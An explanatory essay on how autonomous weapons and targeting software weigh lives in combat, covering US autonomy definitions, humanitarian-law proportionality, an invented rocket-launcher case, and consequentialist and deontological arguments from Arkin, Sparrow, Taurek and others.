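# How a machine should value lives in combat, and who should define the greater good

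## What does it mean for a machine to weigh lives in combat?

A machine weighs lives in combat when a weapon or targeting software applies a rule that permits a certain number of expected deaths in exchange for a military result. Someone writes the rule, someone (often a different person) sets the numbers, and the machine only does the arithmetic. Philosophers, lawyers and officers argued about trading one death against another long before computers existed, but with a machine, people have to settle the answer in advance and in enough detail to program it.

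Weighing lives in combat involves two separate disputes. The first is whether anyone may add up deaths and trade some against others, or whether each person has a claim that no total can override. The second is whose deaths count, how much each counts, and from whose point of view the result is good.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense's policy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines it in nearly the same way, as a weapon system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". The 2012 version had "a human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out the missing word, but the change matters little because the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person.

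The directive also defines an *operator-supervised* weapon as an autonomous weapon that a person can interrupt before it does unacceptable damage. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has picked. So the American scheme depends on who chooses the target and has little to do with how capable the machine is. A semi-autonomous missile may track, sort and home in on its targets by itself, as long as a person chose them.

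A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, while a model of tank does not, but the distinction is difficult to apply in practice. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026 by the online law and policy journal Just Security, describes a hard case. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt down single tanks, the definition doesn't settle whether a person chose those targets. Much also depends on how a military decides to use a weapon. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission alone, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. Israel's Harpy drone arguably met the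 definition in the early 1990s, when it could already find and destroy radar emitters by itself.

A *decision-support system* is software that proposes or ranks targets, or estimates harm, but leaves the order to attack to a person. Militaries use these systems to help identify people and objects, match a weapon to a target, and estimate civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues in *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024) that where the law requires a judgment, such as whether a person is a lawful target, the software may inform the human judgment but must not replace it.

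For the ethics of weighing lives, a system that recommends attacks to a person differs less than it seems to from one that chooses them itself. If a program ranks possible attacks by expected deaths, with the fewest first, it is already applying a rule about how to value lives, whoever gives the order. An officer with forty seconds to decide may well choose the first option.

American policy is also changing. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive. No new text appears to be public, so the 2023 definitions are the latest available. A Bloomberg report that month, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, described a revised targeting doctrine that anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told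 Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

### Distinction, precaution and proportionality

The ICRC stresses that the law of war (international humanitarian law) covers AI like any other means of fighting. But governments were still arguing in November 2026 over whether autonomous weapons need their own binding treaty, the Turkish outlet Anews reported.

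Three rules of international humanitarian law matter most here. *Distinction* allows attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. *Precaution* requires them to take feasible steps to protect civilians. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians still in danger after those steps would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

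That wording allows some civilian deaths. The words "expected" and "anticipated" also mean that a strike is judged by what the commander had reason to believe before the attack, so it does not become disproportionate just because the intelligence later proves wrong.

The philosopher Maciek Zając (2023), following the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso, splits a proportionality judgment into three steps and argues that different people, or a person and a machine, can carry them out separately.

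The first step is to estimate the civilian harm. Most of this is physics, such as whether an apartment block will stand if a 2,000-pound bomb lands on the bridge beside it. Software already helps human staffs with such estimates, and even writers who distrust autonomous weapons mostly accept that a machine could do the basic version. It is harder to decide how far to trace the harm. If the strike on the bridge also knocks out a power plant, people may die a few days later of treatable illnesses because their phones are dead and they can't call an ambulance. Zając counts those deaths, but some lawyers don't think the law requires it.

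The next factor is the anticipated military advantage, which means ground gained or enemy forces destroyed or weakened. It depends heavily on the commander's plan. A tank that blocks the main road of next week's offensive is worth far more to the attacker than an identical tank elsewhere, but only because the commander chose that road. Nobody has a good unit for measuring this advantage. Zając observes that a commander can often estimate how many people an attack will kill, but seldom how many it will save.

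Last, somebody has to judge whether the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage, although the two have no common measure. Zając says that killing two civilians along with three enemy soldiers, when the attack brings no other gain, is perhaps acceptable in fierce city fighting but probably not in most other settings. The legal writer J. D. Wright proposes rating both the harm and the advantage as "marginal", "moderate" or "substantial", then using a nine-box grid to decide whether the harm is excessive. The grid helps in extreme cases, but in the middle ones people still disagree, now about what counts as "moderate" rather than "excessive".

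Lawyers also disagree about what to do in doubtful cases. Under the usual reading of the law, an attack may go ahead unless the harm is clearly excessive. The legal philosopher Adil Haque argues that, ethically, soldiers should hold back unless the attack is clearly proportionate. A human officer can act without choosing between these rules, but a programmer has to choose because the software needs a default for cases it cannot resolve.

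In 2023, Zając thought that no software without human-level understanding could perform the third step. Current models can produce a fluent verdict on whether some harm is excessive. But that verdict would still depend on somebody's standard of "excessive", learned in training or given in instructions, so better software doesn't settle the moral question.

### The rocket-launcher case

An invented example with fixed numbers helps show where the views differ. A rocket launcher with a crew of three is about to fire on a town of 60,000 people. Eight civilians are in the house next to the launcher. The commander who could stop the attack has three options.

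Option A is an air strike, which kills the crew and, on average, 4 of the 8 civilians next door. Option B is a raid by 20 soldiers, which kills the crew and, on average, 1 of the 8 civilians and 2 of the soldiers. In both cases the launcher never fires. Option C is to hold fire, and the crew then launches its rockets, killing on average 6 people in the town.

| Expected deaths | Crew (3) | Civilians next door (8) | Raiding soldiers (20) | Townspeople (60,000) |
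|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: air strike | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B: raid | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C: hold fire | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

"On average" means over many repetitions. A single air strike might kill nobody next door, or all eight. The same figures look different when stated as *ex ante risk*, the chance of harm each person faces before anyone knows who will be harmed. If the danger falls evenly within each group, then in A every civilian next door has a 1 in 2 chance of dying. In B that drops to 1 in 8, and each soldier takes on a 1 in 10 chance. In C each person in the town has a 1 in 10,000 chance.

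The case leaves out nearly everything that makes real decisions hard, including wounded people, wrecked houses, bad intelligence, and how the launcher might be used tomorrow. Real commanders rarely have numbers this clear. The case fixes them so that if two people still disagree about what to do, they can't be disagreeing about the facts.

The three rules of war do apply to it. The launcher and its crew are lawful targets, so distinction rules out neither A nor B. Many moral philosophers would add that the crew are *liable to be killed*, meaning that through their conduct or role they have lost the right not to be attacked. The eight next door have lost no such right, and because of them the commander has to think about proportionality. The raid brings in precaution as well, since it would spare civilians, at a price in soldiers. (Whether a precaution that costs two soldiers is still "feasible"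 is something people can argue about for a long time.)

### Where a value judgment enters

A machine might handle part of this decision, either as a decision-support system that ranks the three options for an officer or as an armed aircraft permitted to carry out option A on its own. In both cases, a judgment about the worth of lives can enter the decision at three points, usually through different people.

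The weighing starts with the designer's rule. Every such system has an *objective*, the rule or quantity that it is built to satisfy or optimise. It might rank options by expected deaths, or it might reject any option that kills more than a set number of civilians and ignore soldiers altogether. These are moral choices, even if they look like engineering ones in the specification. Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review enters formal development, the US Department of Defense requires senior officials to verify that its design and planned use, including the logic by which it selects and attacks targets, account for "risks to non-targets, consistent with commander and operator intent". The directive sets no numerical standard for this. Its glossary also includes a trade-off between lives and missions. It explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable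 levels" while still meeting mission objectives, rather than getting the risk as low as possible by never attacking.

The commander's settings are the second point. In the arrangement Zając defends, a commander judges how much a target matters and sets a limit on the civilian harm that attacking it may cause. The machine estimates the harm and attacks only if the estimate is within the limit. A *civilian casualty cut-off* is a preset limit of this kind, above which an attack needs higher approval or is barred. In the rocket-launcher case, a limit of 5 civilian deaths allows the air strike and a limit of 3 stops it, even though the same people are in the house.

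Zając would extend this from single targets to whole classes, so that commanders decide every few days how many civilian deaths are acceptable to destroy a generic tank on a given stretch of the front. Amoroso rejects such "price tags" because they would turn proportionality into mere counting. Zając replies that nobody needs an exact figure, because reasonable people can agree that a hundred civilians is too many for one tank in almost any circumstances, and that one civilian usually is not. That seems right about the extremes, but it is less helpful to a commander who has to enter one number from the wide range between them.

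The third point is the system's estimate in the field. Someone had to make several choices to arrive at "4 of the 8", and these are easy to miss because the figure looks like a plain fact. They had to decide which deaths count (only those from the blast, or also later ones from a power cut), whether to report the average or something closer to the worst case, and what the software should assume about a house it can't see into. Amoroso would also give some groups of civilians, such as children, more weight than others. Zając rejects this, fearing that if some civilians' lives are worth more, others will start to look like fair targets. Under a limit of 3, a small change in any of these assumptions could decide whether the strike happens.

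Software may have an advantage over a pilot here. A pilot who has a limit on civilian casualties and badly wants the strike to go ahead may underestimate them, perhaps without noticing. Zając points out that software has no such wish, though he does not claim that it is free of bias in general.

The judgment is spread over three points, so each person involved can easily assume that someone else made the moral decision. The designer left the limit to the commander, and the commander relied on the machine's estimate.

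### How lives are weighed, and from whose standpoint

Moral philosophy has terms for the options designers and commanders face. *Consequentialism* is the view that an act or rule is right if its outcome is at least as good as that of any alternative. To compare outcomes that affect different people, consequentialists usually rely on *aggregation*, adding up the harms and benefits across those people into one total. *Deontology* is the view that some acts are wrong because of what they do to a person, even when they produce the better outcome. Deontologists typically believe in *constraints*, which are prohibitions that hold even when breaking them would produce a better total. They can still care about how many people are harmed or helped, but they deny that the numbers are always enough to make an act right.

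*Partiality* means giving more weight to some people's lives because of one's relation to them, such as shared nationality. Whether a view is partial depends on its *standpoint*, the point of view used to weigh lives and judge which outcomes are better or worse. This might be the point of view of one army, one state, or nobody in particular.

People often run the two questions together, as if adding up lives meant treating everyone alike, or as if believing in duties meant looking after one's own. Neither follows. Take someone who is happy to add. Let *c*, *n*, *s* and *t* be the weight that this person gives to the death of a crew member, a civilian next door, a soldier and a townsperson. The expected loss is then

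- 3*c* + 4*n* for the air strike,
- 3*c* + *n* + 2*s* for the raid,
- 6*t* for holding fire.

An impartial adder might set all four letters to the same value. Another impartial adder might set *c* to zero, judging that what the crew are doing makes them liable to be killed, whichever side they are on. An adder who thinks an army should put its own people first would raise *s*, and would also raise *t* if the town is on the army's side. All three are aggregating, but aggregation doesn't determine which weights to use.

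Deontologists, who think some acts are wrong even if they save more lives overall, also have to decide whether everyone is owed the same duties. One might hold that everybody has the same claim not to be killed, whatever their nationality. Another might think a state has strong duties to protect its own citizens and soldiers, and much weaker duties to foreigners.

The philosopher Thomas Hurka, whom Zając quotes, takes a mixed position. He thinks a nation may favour its own civilians over enemy civilians but must weigh its soldiers' lives roughly equally with those of enemy civilians. In practice, Zając reports, commanders often overrate the advantage of the moves they favour and value their own troops above civilians, especially the enemy's. If such a commander sets a machine's limit on civilian casualties, the limit will reflect that preference, even if the designers meant the rule to be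 impartial.

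## Should a machine choose whatever saves the most lives?

A consequentialist who cares about saving lives prefers the option with the fewest total deaths, and no individual death rules an option out. If killing one person were the only way to save two others, and nothing else were at stake, the consequentialist would favour killing that person.

Most consequentialists count more than deaths. Utilitarians, the best-known group of them, add up well-being, so they would also count the wounded and the bereaved, and they might count a child's death as a greater loss than a ninety-year-old's. The rocket-launcher case lists only deaths, and if everyone's death is equally bad, the totals are:

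| Expected deaths | A: air strike | B: raid | C: hold fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the crew | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Counting the crew | 7 | 6 | 6 |

The raid is the best option if the crew's deaths don't count, and it ties with holding fire if they do. A machine that only adds up deaths would then rate those two options equally, although in the raid the army kills four people and loses two soldiers, while if it holds fire the crew kill six townspeople.

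So someone has to decide whose lives count before anyone can work out which choice saves the most. A person who thinks the crew are liable to be killed may leave them out, but the American utilitarian Richard Brandt would have counted them. In a talk at the US military academy at West Point, collected in *The Proceedings of the War and Morality Symposium* (Rains and McRee, 1980), Brandt argued that enemy soldiers have as much right to life as American ones, since they presumably had no part in the decisions that led to the war.

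The crew's deaths could also count for something, but less than other deaths. Suppose the raid is impossible, so the commander must either order the air strike, which would kill 3 crew members and 4 other people, or hold fire, which would lead to 6 deaths. Holding fire is better if the crew count fully (6 deaths to 7), but the strike is better if they are left out (4 to 6). The better choice changes when a crew member's death counts two-thirds as much as anyone else's, because 3 × ⅔ + 4 = 6. Sensors can't measure how much a crew member's death should count. A programmer who writes "minimise expected deaths" has already given it the same weight as any other, perhaps without noticing.

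### Attack by attack, or by rule?

According to *act consequentialism*, the right attack in each case is the one with the best results. According to *rule consequentialism*, an attack is right if it follows the set of rules that would have the best results if people adopted them.

Military history gives some reason to distrust officers who decide each case by the greater good. Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian chief of staff in the 1870–71 war against France, called a war's speedy end its "greatest kindness", as Hayashi recounts in *The pseudo-kindness of wartime lawbreakers*. A German staff manual of 1902 taught officers that true humanity very often lies in ruthlessness. This reasoning is consequentialist, since it justifies a brutal month if that prevents a bloody year. But harsher methods did not bring victory over France any sooner.

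The philosopher Thomas Nagel criticized utilitarian reasoning about war in *War and Massacre* (1972) because it lets people deliberately kill non-combatants whenever the expected gain is large enough. He granted that utilitarians have good reasons to keep some limits, because an exception that helps in one war can set a precedent that does terrible damage later.

Brandt replied to Nagel the same year in *Utilitarianism and the rules of war* (1972). He agreed that some acts are out of bounds for soldiers, whatever the gain. But he thought the rules against those acts are justified because people are better off in the long run if armies accept and enforce them. In his view, whoever chooses the rules should weigh the consequences beforehand, and soldiers should then treat the rules as absolute.

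At West Point, Brandt gave a practical reason for this arrangement. An officer in the middle of a battle is unlikely to weigh long-run costs and benefits well, so someone should do it beforehand and write a book for the officer to follow. His example came from the US Army's manual for field commanders, which barred any atomic weapon that would cause more than 5% civilian casualties, except in a great emergency. Brandt did not vouch for the figure, but he liked that an officer could apply it with a table of blast effects and some idea of where civilians lived. He also insisted that Russian and Hungarian civilians had to count as much as French and German ones. To find good rules, he suggested imagining a conference of nations that all expect to fight a war some day but don't know whether they will be the stronger side.

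The British philosopher R. M. Hare (1972), also answering Nagel in *Rules of war and moral reasoning*, similarly divided moral thinking into two levels. Hare argued that people should learn fairly general principles, chosen for their good results, until these become part of their character. More specific principles can then help in unusual cases or when the general ones conflict.

In *Jus in Bello and the Sophisticated Utilitarian*, David Barnes, a US Army officer and philosopher, imagines such a person commanding a squad that has captured a man who knows where a bomb is buried in a schoolyard. If it goes off, it will kill four soldiers and ten children. Barnes's utilitarian commander still refuses to torture him, because she is committed to the rules of war and thinks armies do less harm when their officers share that commitment. She would break a rule only in an extreme case, and Barnes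 admits that there is no easy way to teach her to recognise one.

William Shaw goes further than Barnes, arguing in *The Rules of War* that utilitarianism is the most plausible moral basis for the accepted rules of war. The publisher of his book on the subject concedes that this view runs counter to the trend in recent work.

All these writers had human beings in mind, and some of their reasons for preferring rules look weaker for a machine. In *Global consequentialism and the morality and laws of war*, Greaves (2016) gives three reasons why people who calculate case by case get worse results: calculating takes too long, people bias the calculation towards what they already want, and constant calculation damages their friendships. Software calculates quickly and has no personal desires or friendships.

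There are good reasons for a machine, like an officer, not to decide on each attack separately by asking what would save the most lives. The number of lives an attack will save depends on what the enemy does next, and a machine's speed doesn't help much with predicting that. Other countries also can't check whether an army has kept a promise to do whatever is best.

People can also skew the calculation through the values they enter. Nagel, who spoke after Brandt at West Point, pointed out that each side in a war thinks its cause is enormously important, so each can set the stakes high enough to justify almost anything. Similarly, if a commander enters a huge value for destroying the launcher, the software will recommend the air strike with no error in its arithmetic. A rule consequentialist would therefore still want fixed limits on the machine, set by someone other than that commander.

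### Would machines kill fewer civilians?

The best-known consequentialist argument for autonomous weapons comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Arkin set it out in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). It runs roughly like this:

1. Human soldiers often break the rules of war.
2. Machines need not protect themselves, and they feel no rage or fear.
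3. Machines could therefore come to kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.
4. If they do, using them is justified.

Arkin bases the claim about soldiers mainly on a 2006 US Army Surgeon General's report on soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% thought all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating people as those with low levels.

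These figures are disturbing, but they don't measure killings. "Mistreating" meant hitting or kicking someone, or damaging property, when there was no need to. Most of the other questions were about attitudes. The figures also come from one army in one occupation, and soldiers at a checkpoint have very different opportunities for cruelty than a bomber crew does.

Many civilians also die in attacks that aren't driven by anger. *It's Time to Rethink the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) begins with the American-led air war against the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria. Commanders called it the most precise air campaign in history, and US officials said it met or exceeded the legal requirements, yet credible reporting found that it killed thousands of civilians. If the officials were right about the law, a machine that followed the law perfectly could also have killed thousands of civilians.

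Arkin's points about self-protection and emotion are more convincing. A soldier who isn't sure whether someone has a gun may shoot first because waiting could be fatal. A robot can wait, because if the person does shoot, the army loses only equipment. Arkin also hopes machines can avoid a mistake people make under stress, when they fit new information to what they already believe. He thinks this mistake contributed to the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

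But all of this depends on how people build and use the machines. An army with six very expensive robots may well tell them to defend themselves. A machine that feels no rage also feels no mercy. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017), in *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, mention the worry that a machine that always used all the force the law allowed would kill people whom soldiers sometimes spare. Arkin's own evidence also suggests that soldiers hold back. He cites an American study from the Second World War in which only 15% of 400 men had fired at enemy positions, though 80% had had the chance. Historians have since doubted that figure. If it is even roughly right, human reluctance has saved a lot of lives, mostly those of enemy soldiers, and anyone who counts the rocket launcher's crew when adding up lives has to count those soldiers too.

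Whether machines would kill fewer civilians also depends on where they fight. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, otherwise a critic of these weapons, says in *Robots and respect* (2016) that some places are much easier than others. There are few civilians under the sea, and tanks and artillery look quite unlike cars on radar. In a town, the machine may have to tell a rifle from a folded umbrella, or a soldier lying in ambush from one lying unconscious. Sparrow thought that some of these judgments would take human-level intelligence. AI has improved enormously since 2016, so that is now less of a barrier, but a clever machine can still lack the information it needs. In the rocket-launcher case, recognising the launcher is easier than knowing that there are eight people in the house next to it.

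Arkin himself wrote that it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed. If the Pentagon's AI only advises officers, as its official told Bloomberg, the number of civilians killed in the American campaigns of 2025 and 2026 is evidence about decision-support systems. It provides very little evidence about Arkin's claim, which concerns machines that choose targets for themselves.

Even for advisory software, a change in the death toll from one war to the next is weak evidence of the software's effect, because the wars differ in many other ways. A useful comparison would look at attacks on the same sort of target, in similar surroundings, with the same intelligence and bombs, and vary only whether a human or the machine picks the target. The humans would need the machine's sensors, because Arkin counts better sensors among the machine's advantages, but they help people too. Someone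 independent would have to count the dead on the ground.

Researchers would also have to record how many attacks the soldiers and the machines each carried out. Suppose soldiers make 100 attacks and kill 30 civilians, while machines make 300 attacks in the same period and kill 60. The machines have killed fewer civilians per attack but twice as many in total. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the extra 200 attacks achieved.

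### Sparing one's own soldiers

Arkin's argument is about civilians, but an impartial count of lives also includes soldiers. In 2010 the philosopher Bradley Strawser proposed a *principle of unnecessary risk*, which is roughly that a state fighting justly should not expose its soldiers to deadly risks it could avoid without losing much military capability. Strawser used it to defend the use of remotely piloted drones.

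The principle seems to fit the rocket-launcher case very well. Suppose machines replace the 20 soldiers in the raid and perform just as well. No soldiers die, so total deaths fall from 3 to 1 if the crew isn't counted, and from 6 to 4 if it is. Either way, the total is lower than in any of the three original options.

Now suppose that the machines are clumsier and kill 2 of the civilians next door, where soldiers would have killed 1. Leaving out the crew, 2 people die instead of the 3 who would die if soldiers went. The impartial adder still sends the machines, accepting an extra dead civilian to save two soldiers. Arkin's argument couldn't justify that choice, because he promised fewer civilian deaths. An army could truthfully say that machines save lives even if the only lives they save are those of its own soldiers.

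Strawser did not think his principle justified autonomous weapons, because he found the moral objections to them strong enough to override it. Erich Riesen disagrees in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association). He accepts that removing a drone pilot in Nevada hardly reduces the risk of death, because the pilot is already about as safe from enemy fire as anyone can be. He therefore extends the principle to psychological harm and guilt. Pilots suffer from trauma, and if a strike goes wrong, the blame may fall mostly on one young person. With an autonomous weapon, designers, companies and regulators would share it. Riesen thinks this is better even if the total blame stays the same, just as it is better for 100 people to feel one unit of pain each than for one person to feel 100.

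Riesen requires the machine to follow the laws of war at least as well as the average system under human control, which should rule out the clumsy raid. His argument about blame is less persuasive. He is right that spreading responsibility thinly won't make the machine careless, but it might make the people who design and test it careless. Nearby civilians would then be harmed for the sake of the pilot's peace of mind.

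### Two civilians instead of three

Even if Arkin is right about the numbers, Sparrow doesn't think that would justify using the machines. A soldier who deliberately or negligently killed two civilians for every ten combatants couldn't excuse it by pointing out that other soldiers typically kill three. Because innocent lives are at stake, Sparrow suggests that the right standard for avoiding such killings may be perfection. It is fair to demand this of soldiers, even though they seldom achieve it, because in a clear sense any soldier could refrain from ever targeting a civilian. If an army can't reasonably expect a machine to keep the rules, only someone who cares solely about the number of deaths could defend sending it.

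A consequentialist can agree that the soldier's excuse fails, because the soldier had the better option of killing no civilians. A commander choosing which force to send may not have that option. If the machines will kill two civilians and the soldiers three, one more civilian will die if the commander sends the soldiers, even though the soldiers ought to behave better.

Part of the disagreement comes from using "expect" to mean both "demand" and "predict". People can demand perfect conduct from soldiers, but no experienced commander predicts it. If it were wrong to send any force that will predictably break the rules sometimes, it would be wrong to send most armies. Sparrow could reply that a soldier who murders someone is responsible for the death, whereas whoever sent a machine is responsible for the people it kills. Many people will find that convincing, but someone who judges only by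 the number of lives saved won't, because the number of deaths is the same.

But the consequentialist reply works only when two and three are the only choices. If the commander could wait an hour until the street is empty, or the manufacturer could halve the error rate by testing for another year, the fact that soldiers would have done worse is no defence. A consequentialist should insist on this as firmly as Sparrow does.

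### Consequences beyond the battlefield

Judging a weapon by its consequences requires counting all of them, including those far from the battle. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that the consequentialist case for autonomous weapons usually leaves most of them out. They call an assessment *narrow* if it covers only what happens on the battlefield, and *wide* if it also covers the effects on peace and security. Arkin's argument is narrow and assumes that armies would fight the same wars as before, only with fewer casualties.

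Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt this, because the fear of losing soldiers helps to keep democracies out of war, and a government may go to war more readily if machines do the fighting. Suppose, using Sparrow's figures, that machines cut civilian deaths from 3 to 2 for every 10 combatants killed. If there are then 50% more wars, each with as many combatants killed as before, the total number of civilian deaths is the same as it was without machines.

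The weapons would also spread. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite the concern that machines would obey a dictator's order to fire on the country's own people, which human troops may refuse. Terrorists might get hold of the weapons, and rival states might start an arms race. Autonomous weapons from two armies could also react to each other in ways nobody planned, so quickly that there would be little time to stop a clash.

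Mistakes could multiply as well. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the example of a drone that fails to recognise certain civilian buildings as civilian in 5% of cases, and whose manufacturer falsifies the tests to show 0.5%. They use it to show how hard it would be to blame anyone. If a fleet of these drones came across 1,000 such buildings, it would misjudge about 50, when its commanders were expecting 5. Human pilots don't all make the same mistake, but every copy of a program has the same flaw and may repeat it along a whole front before anyone notices. However, once engineers have found the flaw, a single update can fix every copy, which isn't possible with pilots.

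The most serious danger Amoroso and Tamburrini describe is that large, very fast swarms might be able to destroy a country's nuclear weapons before it could retaliate. Each side would then have a reason to strike first, and the fear of retaliation, which has helped to prevent nuclear war, would no longer deter them. Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that harms of this kind outweigh the lives saved in battle, so states should ban autonomous weapons. This argument is again rule consequentialist, here applied to a rule for all states.

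They estimate neither the benefit nor the risk, however, and the result depends heavily on guesses. Suppose that autonomous weapons save 1,000 lives a year on the battlefield but add 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills 100 million people. The expected loss is also 1,000 lives a year, which cancels the gain. Nobody can say with any confidence whether the real chance is ten times higher or lower.

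Riesen answers the worry that autonomous weapons would make wars more likely by pointing out that it applies to any technology that makes fighting safer, including the remotely piloted drones that Strawser defends. He rightly says that how far safer weapons lead to more wars is a question of fact, but he also says critics need to show that autonomous weapons would be different. A consequentialist doesn't need to show that, because if drones also make wars more likely, that counts against drones too. The danger from fast swarms is also more closely tied to autonomy, since no human pilot could steer hundreds of aircraft at that speed.

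The calculation for a single government may differ from the one for a worldwide ban. If its rivals already have these weapons, giving them up alone might save nobody. Brandt thought a rule could still be morally required when other nations ignore it, but one would have to show that following it unilaterally does more good than harm.

The rule doesn't have to cover every autonomous weapon, either. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow full autonomy for some defensive systems that attack only objects. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, is broadly this kind of weapon. If the town in the rocket-launcher case had a system that stopped every rocket, no one would die if the machine held fire, so a machine that added up lives impartially would not attack the crew.

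## What is owed to each person, whatever the total?

If the raid is impossible and the crew's deaths don't count, someone who adds up lives will order the air strike, because 4 deaths are fewer than 6. Deontologists object that the people next door were not the crew's target, and that each of them has a claim against the commander not to be killed.

A claim like this is more like a debt than an amount to maximise. If Ben owes Anna £100, he doesn't settle the debt by giving the money to two people who need it more, or by persuading two other debtors to pay up. Similarly, a duty not to kill differs from a duty to minimise killings. The American philosopher Robert Nozick called the idea of minimising rights violations a "utilitarianism of rights". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) counts this idea as consequentialist, because an act is still right only if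 it has the best result.

### Separate lives

People often accept a loss now for a larger gain later, as when a dental patient puts up with the drill to get a healthy tooth. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians apply this sensible way of running one life to a whole society, as if everyone were part of a single person. But if an air strike kills one family to save another, the first family gets nothing back. Robert Nozick argued similarly in 1974 that no larger being called "society" suffers the loss and enjoys the gain, because there are only different people, with one life each. Philosophers call this the *separateness of persons*.

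A consequentialist can accept all of this, including that nobody can compensate the dead, and still think that two deaths are worse than one. In *Should the Numbers Count?*, the philosopher John Taurek (1977) argued that the numbers are irrelevant. He imagined having a drug that could save either one person, who needs all of it, or five others, who need a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an even chance, and he would do the same if the drug could save fifty people instead of five.

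Suppose the drug belongs to the one person, David, and someone tells him it would be worse if the five died. David can ask, "Worse for whom?" It would be worse for each of the five, but not for him. None of them would lose more than David would, since each would lose one life. Taurek concluded that David may keep the drug, and that a friend of David's who owned it could give it to him. Taurek would save five objects from a fire rather than one equally valuable object, but he cared about people because of what they themselves stood to lose.

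Taurek's argument is narrower than it seems, because it is about whom to help, not whom to kill, and it sets aside special obligations. He thought an army doctor with medicine for five American soldiers would be wrong to give it to a foreign friend instead. A commander with a duty to defend the town has the same sort of obligation.

In a closer military case, a missile-defence system has one interceptor left and two rockets are coming in, one towards a house with one person and the other towards a house with five. If the operator owes nothing special to anyone in either house, Taurek's view implies that the software should choose at random.

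Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, questioned inferring what others may do from what David may do, using a choice between one stranger's life and another stranger's arm. Taurek held that if the second stranger may keep his arm, a bystander may save the arm too. But the stranger would be giving up his own arm, while the bystander would lose nothing. The operator of the interceptor is in the bystander's position, so David's right to save himself is a very poor guide to what the operator may do.

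Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon suggested a way to justify saving the five without adding up claims. If there is one person in each house, their equally strong claims balance, and a coin toss is fair. If another person is then added to one of the houses and the operator still tosses a coin, the newcomer can complain that the decision is the same as if she weren't there. Nobody in the other house has a claim that balances hers, so her claim breaks the tie.

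A follower of Taurek can answer that the coin toss takes the newcomer into account, since it gives her the same even chance as everyone else, but her presence doesn't reduce the other person's chance to nothing. That answer is consistent. But if five deaths are no worse than one, there is also nothing wrong with saving the one for no particular reason, and few deontologists accept this. Many would save the five, and some would hold a lottery that gives the larger group a better chance.

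Even under Kamm and Scanlon's argument, small harms can't add up to outweigh a death, because claims balance only if they are similarly strong. In Scanlon's example, a technician at a television station is trapped and suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match. He should get help at once, however many millions are watching. By the same reasoning, an operator shouldn't let a rocket kill one person to spare 60,000 people an evening without electricity. Someone who adds up welfare has to accept that enough such evenings would outweigh the death.

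### Who has lost the right not to be attacked?

An interceptor only saves people, but anyone who uses a weapon that kills some people to save others has to justify the killing to those who die. In war, the usual justification is that they are liable to be killed, meaning that they have lost their right not to be.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer held that all combatants lose their right to life simply by fighting, while civilians keep theirs. Soldiers on both sides may therefore kill each other, whichever side is in the right. Jeff McMahan and other *revisionists* argue instead that people lose their right to life by being responsible for a *wrongful* threat. Seth Lazar, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on war, gives the example of the Kurdish fighters who rescued Yazidis from genocide by the Islamic State group. The Kurds were a deadly threat to the group's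 fighters, but that surely didn't give the group's fighters a right to kill the Kurds.

On both accounts, the rocket crew is liable if it is firing at the townspeople. But the accounts differ about the 20 raiding soldiers. On Walzer's account, the crew doesn't wrong the soldiers by shooting back. On McMahan's, soldiers who are rightly stopping an attack on a town keep their right to life, so the two who die in the raid are wronged, much as the townspeople would be.

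The revisionist account leads to what Lazar calls the *responsibility dilemma*. Civilians pay taxes and vote, and in modern industrial countries up to a quarter of the population works in war-related industries. If a little responsibility is enough for liability, many civilians become legitimate targets, but if it takes a lot, many soldiers stop being legitimate targets, including perhaps a frightened conscript who carries ammunition for the launcher.

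Lazar's solution is that killing a civilian is worse than killing a soldier, even if neither is liable, because civilians are usually more vulnerable and soldiers take on a role meant to draw fire away from them. Killing a soldier who isn't liable can then be justified by a smaller gain than killing a civilian. Sparrow, drawing on Nagel, argues that even a liable enemy may be owed some respect.

The eight people next door have done nothing to lose their rights. The crew may have parked there on purpose, hoping the civilians' presence would deter the commander from attacking. Some writers think an attacker may then give the civilians' lives less weight, because the enemy is to blame for the danger. Lazar objects that people should lose protection only through their own conduct. If the aim of discounting their lives is to discourage the use of human shields, the attacker is also using their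 deaths to influence someone else.

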